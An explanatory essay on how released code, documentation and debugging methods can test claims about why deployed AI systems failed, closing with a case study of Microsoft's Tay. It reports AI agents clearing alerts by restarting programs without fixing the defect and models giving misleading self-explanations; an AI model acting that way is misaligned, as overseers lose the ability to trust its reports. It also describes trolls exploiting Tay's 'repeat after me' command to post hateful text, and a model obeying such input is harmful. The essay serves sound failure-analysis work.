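# Using released code and architecture to test claims about how deployed AI systems failed

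## What companies release, and what can fail in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a machine-learning model together with the software, instructions and servers that make it available to users. When one fails in public, people tend to offer explanations within hours. They may say that users taught it bad behavior, an engineer changed an instruction, the company switched to a cheaper model without announcing it, or a server had a bug. Each is a mechanism claim, a statement that a particular part of the system caused the failure by working in a particular way.

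Outsiders can check some claims about the mechanism behind a failure because companies publish pieces of their systems, and other pieces occasionally leak. These pieces, called artifacts, include source code, downloadable model files, an operator's written instructions, technical papers, documentation and change logs. Companies often release nothing about the part that failed, or release a document about a related part instead, so it helps to know the parts of a system first.

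### One message, there and back

Suppose a customer opens a shoe shop's support assistant and types, "Can I still return the boots I bought in March?"

The message first reaches the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. The harness builds the model's input, runs its tools and manages its memory. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a neural network that only takes in text and produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic LLM, meaning one that can carry out tasks, as an LLM plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites an example from the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

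A harness is mostly a loop. As *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes it, the software sends the current state of the task to the model, scans the output for a request to use a tool (such as one that looks up an order or edits a file), runs the tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task appears complete. The model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also selects which earlier messages and files to include. A mistake in that selection can make a capable model appear to have forgotten earlier information.

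Some messages never reach the model because a scripted template answers them. A scripted template is a hand-written rule that pairs an input pattern with a fixed or copied response. For example, a rule might answer "repeat after me" by echoing whatever follows. Such a rule can make a system output vile text even if the system has learned nothing from anyone.

If no template matches the question about boots, the harness puts the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, in front of it. The shop's prompt might read "Be polite and never promise a refund." The harness sends this prompt with every call to the model, so a careless line in it affects every conversation from the moment it goes live.

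The assistant also needs the returns policy, which it probably did not learn in training. Retrieval software searches the shop's documents and adds the passages most likely to be relevant to the model's input. If the search finds last year's policy, the assistant will probably give the customer that policy in fluent prose. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), argues that the risk of such an assistant often depends less on the model than on who may read which stored documents, how far its connections to other systems reach, and what its caches (temporary stores of recent data) retain.

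The assembled text then passes through the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network outputs. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4, for example. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Faults in the weights include false associations, biases and odd verbal habits, and they can appear in every product that uses the same model.

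This arithmetic happens on the serving stack, which is the servers, routing and numerical code that run the model and return its output. In February 2024, ChatGPT gave users word sequences that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to low-level code that produced wrong numbers on certain configurations of graphics chips. That account gives no indication of a fault in the weights.

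An output filter may check the reply before the customer sees it. The filter is a separate program, often a small classifier, that can block or replace the reply.

The training pipeline produces the weights before customers use the system. Engineers gather text, train the model on it, then adjust the model's behavior with further examples and ratings. The weights of most current assistants stay fixed between releases. A system with online learning, however, updates its model or stored responses from live user input while it is in service. For example, a bot might save users' insults and later use them as replies. "It learned from trolls" is a claim about online learning, and most people remember it from Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

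| Part | Typical failure | Artifact most likely to show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted template | Echoes abuse, or gives a canned line in the wrong place | Source code or rule files |
| Harness | Drops context, misuses a tool, sends a bad default setting | Source code and its commit history |
| System prompt | The same slant or style in every conversation | Published or leaked prompt |
| Retrieval or search | Stale, wrong or private material in the answer | Rarely any; links shown with the answer help |
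| Weights | False statements, bias, verbal habits across products | Open weights, which outsiders can rerun |
| Serving stack | Garbled or degraded text, sometimes for only some users | Usually only the operator's own account |
| Output filter | Blocks harmless replies or passes harmful ones | System card, in outline |
| Training pipeline | Faults that survive a change of prompt or harness | Technical paper or data documentation, seldom complete |
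| Online learning | Behavior that drifts with what users type | Design paper or source code |

### What the documents contain and omit

The model card is the oldest of the standard documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as demographic groups) that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most useful entry for someone investigating a failure may be the model's version, which the card should include partly so that readers can match known bugs to the right version. Under the proposal, developers who can't describe the training data should still give minimal details, such as how the data break down across groups. A model card describes only the model, so it is not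 meant to cover a deployed system's prompt, document search or filters.

Nearly all developers now publish something called a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, but their quality is very uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviews 100 cards and finds that technical categories appear in over 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appear in fewer than half.

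A system card should fill this gap, because it is meant to describe the whole system. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long ones with their major models, mostly about capabilities, limits and safety test results. But Sidhpurwala and colleagues find that most system cards still focus on the model and leave out the gateway, caches, document stores and guardrails, and that few keep a running record of failures after deployment. They are promoting their own format, which gives them a reason to criticize existing cards, but readers can check the claim against the cards themselves. Even their format would withhold filter thresholds and the exact prompts testers used to break the system, because attackers could use both.

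An architecture paper describes a model's components, size and training objective, and sometimes its data. From this, a reader can determine whether the design includes any way for a user's message to change the model, but not which prompt or settings a company's servers were using on the day of a failure.

The best artifact for that kind of detail is a commit history, the record that version-control software keeps of every change to a body of code. Each entry gives the exact lines changed, the date, the author and a short note. The history omits everything outside the repository, which usually includes the weights and the live settings on the servers. A suspicious line in the history may also never have run during the failure. Sometimes code becomes public without its history. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that when Anthropic accidentally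 exposed Claude Code's source in March 2026, outsiders got around 500,000 lines of harness code and no weights.

A change log is the company's own summary of what it altered in each release. The people who write it record what they meant a change to do, so it can omit what the change actually did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change that engineers shipped as an efficiency improvement but that, because of a bug, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. An honest log entry written on the day of release would have mentioned only the efficiency improvement.

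That update is a post-mortem, a written account, usually by the operator, of what failed, why, and what the operator changed. Of these documents, only the post-mortem is written to explain a failure, but the party under suspicion selects the evidence in it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their flagship models. Five companies described the model's architecture in detail, five released weights, and only IBM released code that would let outsiders train and run the model. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic information about the model, a category that includes its size and components. The average score on the properties of the training data was 15%. Every company published a change log, but six had no published protocol for numbering versions, which makes it hard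 to know which model an entry refers to. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the 2025 index added 55 new indicators and made others stricter.

Companies appear to disclose less about the safety of products built around models than about other aspects of them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public sources. They found no information for 227 of 1,350 items overall (17%), and for 135 of the 240 safety-related items (56%). They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

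### Why the mechanism matters

An engineer can delete a bad scripted template in an afternoon and be fairly sure the problem has gone. Bad training data takes longer to fix, because someone has to find the offending material, remove or outweigh it, retrain the model, and then test whether the behavior has disappeared. A company that mistakes a template problem for a training data problem wastes months, and one that makes the opposite mistake announces a fix that doesn't work. In its update, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes, each of which needed its own repair. Engineers restored a default setting, corrected the code that deleted reasoning, and withdrew a line of the system prompt.

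Who gets blamed also depends on the diagnosis. If users corrupted a chatbot, the operator can present itself as the victim of abuse, even though someone decided to let the chatbot learn from strangers. If a template caused the failure, the blame can be traced to the engineer who wrote it. Blaming the model is perhaps most comfortable for everyone, since it suggests a mysterious machine and no particular decision. The operator, the users and the press can each prefer a different explanation, so it is useful to have evidence that doesn't depend on any of them.

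A failure cannot always be traced to a single part, though. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers increasingly train leading models with a specific harness in the loop, so the choice of harness affects how the model performs. A failure can then come from a mismatch between the model and the harness, and replacing either might fix it. Similarly, the prompt line that Anthropic withdrew did its damage in combination with other prompt changes.

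### Asking the chatbot what went wrong

Asking a chatbot why it failed is easy but yields weak evidence, though screenshots of the replies often circulate as confessions. A chatbot produces an explanation as it does any other text, by generating likely continuations, and does not have to consult a record of what happened. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can itself change the decision, and that models give coherent but misleading rationales because of bias, invention or a tendency to please the user. It also states that LLMs have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs.

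That last point is probably too strong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether each of two slightly different patients has heart disease. A model answered the question about one patient and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict what the first would answer about the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure of success, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

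$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{with} - Acc_{without}}{1 - Acc_{without}}$$

Here $Acc$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, an NSG of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves.

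But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped. Being persuasive doesn't make an explanation more trustworthy either. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, but that some prompts made explanations look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful.

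Even the encouraging results apply poorly to public failures. Mayne and colleagues asked which facts in a question swayed a yes-or-no answer. A user who wants to know why an assistant got worse on a particular day needs information about caches, routing and code releases, which the model normally doesn't receive. The system prompt is a partial exception, because its text is in the model's input and a chatbot can sometimes recite it, though it can also make one up. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* repeats the wording that xAI's chatbot Grok gave for its own instructions, but warns that Grok is not a reliable source. If a chatbot recites the same text word for word in many new conversations, that text deserves more trust than a single screenshot, but less than the published prompt.

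Sometimes a failure destroys the information a chatbot would need to explain it. The bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning while the model kept working. If a user had then asked why it had just edited a file, the model would have answered without the reasoning that led to the edit.

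## How code can support or rule out an explanation

A chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence, so an investigator needs the system's released code and architecture. But code can rule out an explanation only if the explanation is specific, and most public explanations are vague at first.

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant begins insulting customers one Tuesday, and people blame trolls. Testing this explanation requires a specific mechanism, such as that the assistant saves users' messages as replies and reused abusive ones on Tuesday. Rival explanations make different predictions about when the failure occurs, which users it affects, which inputs trigger it, and how the output is worded.

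| Mechanism claim | Timing | Users affected | Triggering inputs | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It learned insults from users | Builds up after abuse arrives | Anyone, including polite customers | Questions resembling the abusive chats | Close to what other users typed earlier |
| A scripted template echoed them | Possible since the template was added | Only people who used the command | One fixed pattern | Identical to what the same user just typed |
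| Someone edited the system prompt | Starts with the edit, stops when it is undone | Everyone who gets that prompt | Almost any | One theme, varied phrasing |
| The shop switched models | Starts with the switch | Everyone moved to the new model | Many | Habits also seen in other products using that model |
| A server produced wrong numbers | Starts with a software or hardware change | People routed to the affected servers | Unrelated to content | Garbled more often than rude |

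Screenshots can narrow the list of explanations before anyone reads the code. If every insult repeats what the same customer typed a moment earlier, the template is much more likely to be the cause than the other candidates. But some explanations predict similar patterns. A company that tries a new prompt on a tenth of its users will produce a pattern much like that of a server fault. It also helps to write down the predictions before reading the code, because a harness of 500,000 lines will contain something suspicious whatever the cause was.

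### Present, reachable, active, decisive

If the investigator finds a "repeat after me" rule in the assistant's code, the answers to four questions determine whether the rule explains the insults.

To explain the failure, the rule has to be present in the code, which the investigator can check by reading it. The rule also has to be reachable, meaning that the customers' messages could have triggered it. The investigator traces a message through the program and looks for anything that would stop it from reaching the rule, such as a setting that disables the rule for live customers. Then the rule has to have been active, meaning that it ran during the failure. Checking this normally requires logs, which outsiders rarely see. Finally, the rule has to be decisive, meaning that the failure disappears when the rule is removed. Testing this requires an experiment. The investigator can switch the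 rule off and rerun the same messages (an ablation), patch the rule, or run older versions of the software to see whether the failure began when the rule was added.

A rule can be present, reachable and active without having caused the failure. For example, a few customers may have been trying the echo command on Tuesday while an edited prompt produced the insults in the screenshots. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) use the common definition of a cause as a preceding event without which the effect would not have occurred, and conclude from it that analysis can show that something was not the cause, but only testing can show that it was. So reading the code can rule out a claim at the first or second question, but it can't confirm one at the fourth.

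Logs don't establish the cause of a failure either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell from a finished transcript what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) adds that the step where an agent carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where it decided on it. An agent might issue a wrong refund at step 12 because it opened the wrong policy at step 3.

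The part that reports an error may be working properly. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shop whose inventory service had no running programs behind it because of a setup fault. The shopping-cart service logged 609 refused connections during the failure, up from 43 before it. Inventory logged no errors because it had stopped receiving requests. Statistical methods that look for rising numbers ranked inventory's request count second to last among 373 measurements.

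### How far a search of the code should move the odds

Released code often differs slightly from the code that was running, and systems that did not fail may also contain the feature suspected of causing the failure. Simple arithmetic shows how much each problem matters.

Let $m$ be the probability that the released code matches what ran during the failure, and let $a$ be the probability of finding the suspect feature even if the claim is false. Assume that if the claim is true and the code matches, the feature is certain to be there. Assume also that code that doesn't match is uninformative, so that the feature turns up in it with probability $a$ whether or not the claim is true. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Finding the feature multiplies them by

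$$\frac{m + (1-m)a}{a} = \frac{m}{a} + (1-m)$$

and not finding it multiplies them by

$$\frac{(1-m)(1-a)}{1-a} = 1-m.$$

The table starts from a 50% chance that the claim is true. The numbers are illustrative, and in a real case both $m$ and $a$ would be rough guesses.

| $m$ | $a$ | Factor if found | Probability if found | Factor if not found | Probability if not found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
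| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 82% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 55% | 0.1 | 9% |

The factor for not finding the feature depends only on $m$, so code can rule out a mechanism only as firmly as the investigator has established the match. If the probability of a match is 50%, a claim that began at 50% still has a one-in-three chance of being true after a thorough search finds nothing. The calculation also assumes that the feature would be in the released part, so finding nothing in a leaked harness is not evidence against a claim about the weights.

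When the search finds the feature, $a$ matters more. Even a perfect match can't multiply the odds by more than $1/a$, so if 80% of systems for which the explanation is false also have the feature, finding it raises the odds by a quarter at most. This limits how strongly Tay's echo command can support the inference that it used AIML, a rule language for chatbots in which such commands are common.

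*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) gives a measured example from a bank's computer system. Standard tools flag log lines containing words such as "failure", but Java software writes "Allocation Failure" whenever it does a certain routine memory cleanup. The component at fault was among those flagged in 99% of incidents but had the highest anomaly score in only 8%. The paper proposes counting how often each signal appears when nothing is wrong, which amounts to measuring $a$. An investigator of a public failure can similarly check whether earlier versions that behaved well contain the suspect code.

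Establishing $m$ is harder than comparing version numbers, though for open weights, statistical tests can check whether a service runs the released model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to restore a simulated environment, in which tools sometimes fail at random, to 24 saved states. The restored copies were byte-for-byte identical to the originals and started from the same random seed. Even so, they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. Five copies of the same state always agreed with each other. The saved files didn't record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers restored that too, all 24 states matched. The test used no language model and the final grade never changed, so it doesn't show how often such a mismatch would alter a real outcome.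 But if two outsiders download the same release and get the same result, they have shown only that their copies match each other.

### Bisection and delta debugging

If several versions of the software still run, an investigator can use bisection to look for the change that introduced the failure. They start with a version that works and a later one that fails, then test the version halfway between them. If that version fails, the fault was already present by then; otherwise it entered later. Each test rules out half of the candidates, and the investigator repeats the search on the rest. Git, the standard version-control program, has a built-in command for this.

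Bisection needs few tests to find the change that caused a bug, because each test halves the number of candidates. The dataset that Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) built for *BISCEPTER* records 221,779 changes to GCC, a widely used compiler, and about 18 tests would narrow these to one. In 8,172 bug reports from GCC, the Linux kernel and the database MariaDB, they also found that half of the changes responsible were in the most recent 0.69% of the history, so it is sensible for users to suspect the latest update first.

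The method needs an ordered history, a test that can run on each version, and a single switch from good to bad, after which every version fails. The last two requirements are hard to meet with AI systems because their failures often come and go. Suppose a faulty version fails in 30% of runs. It would still pass a single run 70% of the time, so one clean run is weak evidence that a version is good. It would pass ten runs in a row only about 3% of the time, so the investigator may need ten runs per version where an ordinary bug needs one.

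Investigators can also search the code's history by reading the changes, which is a good way to choose which ones to test. *LLMBisect* (2025) reports that a language model comparing candidate changes picked the one that caused the bug 91% of the time, against an average of 41.5% for earlier tools.

Delta debugging helps when the history is missing or several changes act together. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced the method after an upgrade to GDB, a program for finding bugs, stopped GDB from working with DDD, the graphical front end that Zeller used. The upgrade had altered 178,000 lines, with no record of the individual steps. Zeller's tool split the difference into 8,721 changes and tested combinations of them. After 470 tests and 48 hours, it had isolated one line, where GDB's developers had replaced "arguments" with "argument list" in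 a message. DDD read GDB's messages and couldn't parse the new wording. Grouping the changes beforehand by directory, file and shared names reduced the search to 289 tests and 20 hours.

The new wording was better English than the old, and it's hard to imagine anyone picking it out of 178,000 lines by reading.

For example, a program might have eight changes, of which numbers 3 and 6 cause a failure only when both are present. The tool first tests changes 1 to 4 alone, then 5 to 8 alone, and the program works both times. Since all eight together fail, the failure must require changes from both halves. The tool therefore keeps 5 to 8 in place while it searches the first half, and finds that adding 3 brings the failure back. Then it keeps 1 to 4 in place, searches the second half and finds 6. The whole search takes seven tests. Ordinary bisection, which adds changes in order of date, would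 have reported only change 6, because the failure appeared when that change was added.

Some combinations of changes won't run, so the tool splits the changes into smaller groups and tries again. These retries account for most of the 470 tests on GDB. If two independent changes each cause the failure, the tool finds one, and the investigator has to undo it and search again to find the other.

The same procedure works on inputs, and an outsider may not need any code to use it. Cleve and Zeller applied their tool to a web browser that crashed while printing a certain page. The tool reduced 95 user actions to 3 in 39 tests, and reduced the page from 896 lines to one in 57 tests. Someone with a long chat that ends in an insult could similarly remove messages and rerun the shorter versions until removing any one of the remaining messages makes the insult disappear. This would identify a specific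 input that triggers the failure. The procedure would work best on failures that recur reliably, and it can be slow, because in the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the number of pieces of input.

### How often automated diagnosis is right

Researchers who study automated root-cause analysis give a program, now usually an LLM agent, the logs and measurements of a broken system and ask it to find what broke. In many of these studies, the researchers broke the system themselves, so they know the answer and can count the program's mistakes. This is rarely possible with a public failure.

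Accuracy at diagnosing failures has risen quickly. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 11% of the 335 failures in OpenRCA, an early benchmark. Bi and colleagues tested many methods on 90 cases from eight public datasets. They counted a case as solved if the first answer named the right service, machine or group of containers. Random guessing scored 5.5%, statistical and causal methods scored 6% to 39%, and published LLM agents with hand-built procedures scored 16% to 53%. Simple harnesses that let the model decide how to reason scored 65% to 77% with three mid-priced models. OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored about 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

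I read that 87% as an upper limit reached under easy conditions. The 90 cases exclude failures that had several faults or left no visible evidence, and a correct answer only has to name where something went wrong, not explain what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra reached 65% on the 20 more realistic incident tasks in *Incident-Arena* (2026).

Identifying how a system failed is usually harder than identifying where it failed. In Wang, Yu and colleagues' *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), the older model GPT-5 identified the faulty component in 86% of cases on one test system and the type of fault in 69%. In about a third of all cases, it gave the right diagnosis without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly identified that file uploads had failed but attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The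 real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers.

### Plausible suspects, partial causes and lucky fixes

The most common temptation is to stop after showing that the suspected code is present. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live systems. Their diagnoses were correct in 38% to 73% of runs, depending on the agent and how much unrelated noise the researchers added. The agents consistently took the first plausible anomaly for the cause, and several found evidence of the real cause but discarded it because it didn't fit their explanation. In one problem, the researchers made a disk return occasional read errors. The agents blamed the application's error-handling code, which was present but wasn't the cause, and none proposed checking the disk.

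Another error is to assume that a failure has only one cause. Clark and colleagues set up a hotel-booking system that gave each internal request 50 milliseconds to finish and retried failures up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief shortage of processing power made requests time out and retry together, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the shortage had ended. Explaining this failure requires both the settings and the shortage. No agent identified both causes in any problem of this kind. In one run, the agent found the resource shortage but then dismissed the retry settings as a side effect. The GDB failure also had two causes, the new message and a front end that expected the old one. Zeller could fix it by undoing the change in GDB, and a later version of the front end, DDD, also fixed it.

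People also mistake recovery for proof of the diagnosis. In *SREGym*, agents whose diagnosis was wrong still fixed the system 22% to 62% of the time. Some corrected themselves along the way, but others applied a standard remedy for the symptom that happened to work. Clark and colleagues also note that in ITBench, another benchmark, a loop that just keeps restarting programs "solves" 8 of 18 problems by clearing the alert while the defect remains. Coding agents also succeed by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which, depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests had reached a correct patch through chaotic or unverified steps.

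A control run helps show whether a correction fixed a failure or the agent would have succeeded on another try anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had models diagnose 62 failed runs by AI agents doing back-office work for a simulated shop. Each model named one step and proposed a replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue, five times. They also did five control runs with the agent's original action and subtracted the control success rate. A diagnosis would score 60 points if the agent succeeded in four of five corrected runs and one of five control runs. The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points, and five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. A high score shows that the correction worked, but an earlier mistake may still have led to the failure.

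Benchmarks that check diagnoses against human or model labels are easier to game. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing ones. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) includes a method resembling bisection. A model reads a log, judges which half contains the decisive mistake, and repeats with that half. The method never runs anything, so each choice rests only on the model's judgment. *DoVer* (2025) instead tests each suspected mistake by changing it and rerunning the task. In its main experiments, this made 18% to 28% of failed runs succeed, and it confirmed or refuted most of the suspected mistakes.

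A company may ship a fix for a public failure on Monday and see complaints fade by Wednesday. The fix may have worked, but shipping it also restarted the servers, the same release may have contained other changes, and some of the angriest users may have left. The company can test whether the suspected fault caused the failure by putting it back on a test system, with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the failure returns.

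## Microsoft's Tay: learning from users, a scripted command or bad training data

Nobody outside Microsoft has been able to run that kind of test on Tay, a chatbot the company launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. Microsoft released neither Tay's code nor a paper on its design, whereas Meta later published the design of its chatbot BlenderBot 3. People have still explained Tay's failure confidently, usually by saying that trolls taught it to be racist.

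### From launch to apology

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated the online speech of Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft didn't detail the technology and said only that it had built Tay from public data, AI and material written by staff who included improvisational comedians. Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," a line Ingram (2016) quoted in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* the day after the launch.

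Users of /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan, started a thread about Tay at 11:00 that morning and spent hours provoking it. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user found that Tay would copy text when told "repeat after me." Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on the board. These times come from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who reconstructed the day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016).

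By the end of the day, Tay had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent game developer. Shortly after midnight it posted that it needed sleep, and in the morning Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets. Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016).

Microsoft gave three accounts of the failure in two days. On Thursday it told reporters, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," and said these responses reflected how some people were interacting with the bot. In another statement that day, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills." On Friday, March 25, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning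 from Tay’s introduction* (2016), writing that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that the company had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack." Lee did not name the vulnerability, as The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) pointed out the same day.

The wording of Lee's post fits a single faulty command somewhat better than general learning from users, and CNN (2016) took the post's word "vulnerability" to mean the "repeat after me" command. But an engineer could also call an unguarded learning process a vulnerability, so the post doesn't rule out either explanation.

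### Three things "it learns" could mean

Most of the press described Tay as a case of online learning. Ingram called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning," and CNN reported that the bot picked up new language as people talked to it. But a company that says its chatbot learns might mean any of three things.

The bot might add what users type to a shared model or store of replies while it is running. It might keep notes on each user and adapt its replies to that person. Or engineers might save the conversations and use them to build a later version. Only the first kind of learning is both shared and live, so only it would let trolls corrupt what other people see on the same day.

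Microsoft's public statements are compatible with all three explanations. On launch day, one of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed that the bot gets smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you" (Walker, 2016), which sounds like adapting to an individual. In a news report from the same week, a spokeswoman said Microsoft would use whatever Tay learned to "inform future products." Lee wrote that the company expected the AI to improve through more interaction, but did not say how quickly.

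Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described a more specific mechanism in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). In Hammond's account, Tay recorded users' words, cut them up and reassembled them in its replies and tweets. Hammond cited no code or logs, and ended by wishing for an explanation of where each tweet had come from.

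Online learning can ruin a chatbot. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. He or she read the logs and traced the bot's anti-Asian messages to one particularly vitriolic user. Comparable evidence for Tay would be a distinctive phrase that one user typed and that Tay later sent, unprompted, to someone else.

Thomas originally claimed in a blog post that text dictated with "repeat after me" entered Tay's language system and became available for later conversations. Thomas later looked for examples, found none, and added an update retracting the claim. Tay appeared only to repeat the text straight after the command, and users then spread screenshots of the result.

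I would give that search some weight, but not much. Thomas could see only public posts, Microsoft was deleting tweets, and Tay also held conversations on Kik and GroupMe. But the trolls were publicizing everything they got Tay to write, and they would have been most eager to show Tay repeating it later to an innocent stranger.

### The repeat command

In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), security specialist Davi Ottenheimer argued that Tay had learned nothing from its abusers. He said a user typed "repeat after me," Tay agreed to do its best, and the user then typed something offensive, which Tay posted. The user took a screenshot of only the last step, which made the sentence look like Tay's own.

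Ottenheimer says he analyzed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. His post includes no dataset or count, and he described the examples he shared on Twitter as a small, non-random sample. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and reached the weaker conclusion that copying explained many of the nastiest ones but that others were unprompted.

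The times of the best-known tweets don't settle the matter. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, list a friendly tweet about humans being "super cool" and two of the most hateful ones, with timestamps about 15 hours apart. Tay ran for about 16 hours, so the hateful pair must have come near the end, when the instructions had been on 4chan for hours. That is what one would expect if people were using the command, but abuse that built up through learning would also be worst at the end. (Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes." The timestamps in their own table put more than 12 hours between those two tweets.)

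### Thomas's "smoking gun"

Thomas went further and looked for the command's origin in public code. A reader had commented that chatroom bots written in the rule language AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language) used to have a similar feature. The best-known of these bots is ALICE, which Richard Wallace released as free software. As *Anatomy of ALICE* explains, such a bot is a set of scripted templates, which AIML calls "categories." A simple one looks like this:

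```xml
<category>
  <pattern>REPEAT THIS *</pattern>
  <template>"<star/>"</template>
</category>
```

Suppose a user types "Repeat this: the shop is closed." The program that runs the rules removes the punctuation, ignores capitalization, and compares the message with its stored patterns. The asterisk is a wildcard that matches one or more words. An exact word takes priority over an asterisk, so this rule is chosen over a catch-all rule with only an asterisk as its pattern. The star tag then copies the words the wildcard matched, and the bot answers "the shop is closed." The rule doesn't save the sentence, so it doesn't affect what the bot says to the next user.

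In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), Thomas reported finding patterns for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a fork of ALICE's files on GitHub. A fork is a copy that can be changed separately from the original. Thomas also typed both phrases into Base ALICE, a version of the bot running on a public web page.

| Bot | Response to "repeat after me" | Response to "repeat this X" |
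| --- | --- | --- |
| Fork of ALICE's 2001 files | Declines to "play word games" | "X" |
| Base ALICE on the web | "..." | "X" |
| Tay | Agrees, then copies the user's next message | Thomas reports no test |

Thomas inferred from this that Tay used the ALICE library "or similar AIML library," and that an old rule had remained because of poor quality control. Ottenheimer then cited the finding as "scientific proof."

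But the phrase that worked on Tay did not work on either version of ALICE. If Microsoft had copied these rules unchanged, Tay would have refused the request or answered with three dots, and the trolls would have had to find "repeat this" instead. Microsoft could have rewritten the rule, but then the public files would not show what Tay's rule was, and the main reason for linking Tay to ALICE would be gone.

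Another difference is that ALICE's "repeat this" rule copies text from the same message, whereas Tay, in Ottenheimer's description, first agreed and then copied the next message. AIML can handle this because a rule can also depend on the bot's previous line, a feature Wallace (2001) uses in one of ALICE's own files. So Tay's command could have been written in AIML, but it could have been written just as easily in most other programming languages.

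Repeat commands were also common, so by the earlier odds calculation, finding one is weak evidence. Steve Worswick, the creator of the chatbot Mitsuku, offers a file in *Free AIML Files from Mitsuku Creator Square Bear a.k.a. Steve Worswick* that makes a bot copy the user until the user says "Stop copying me" twice. Ingram mentions that SmarterChild, a popular messaging bot from around 2000, also repeated users' statements.

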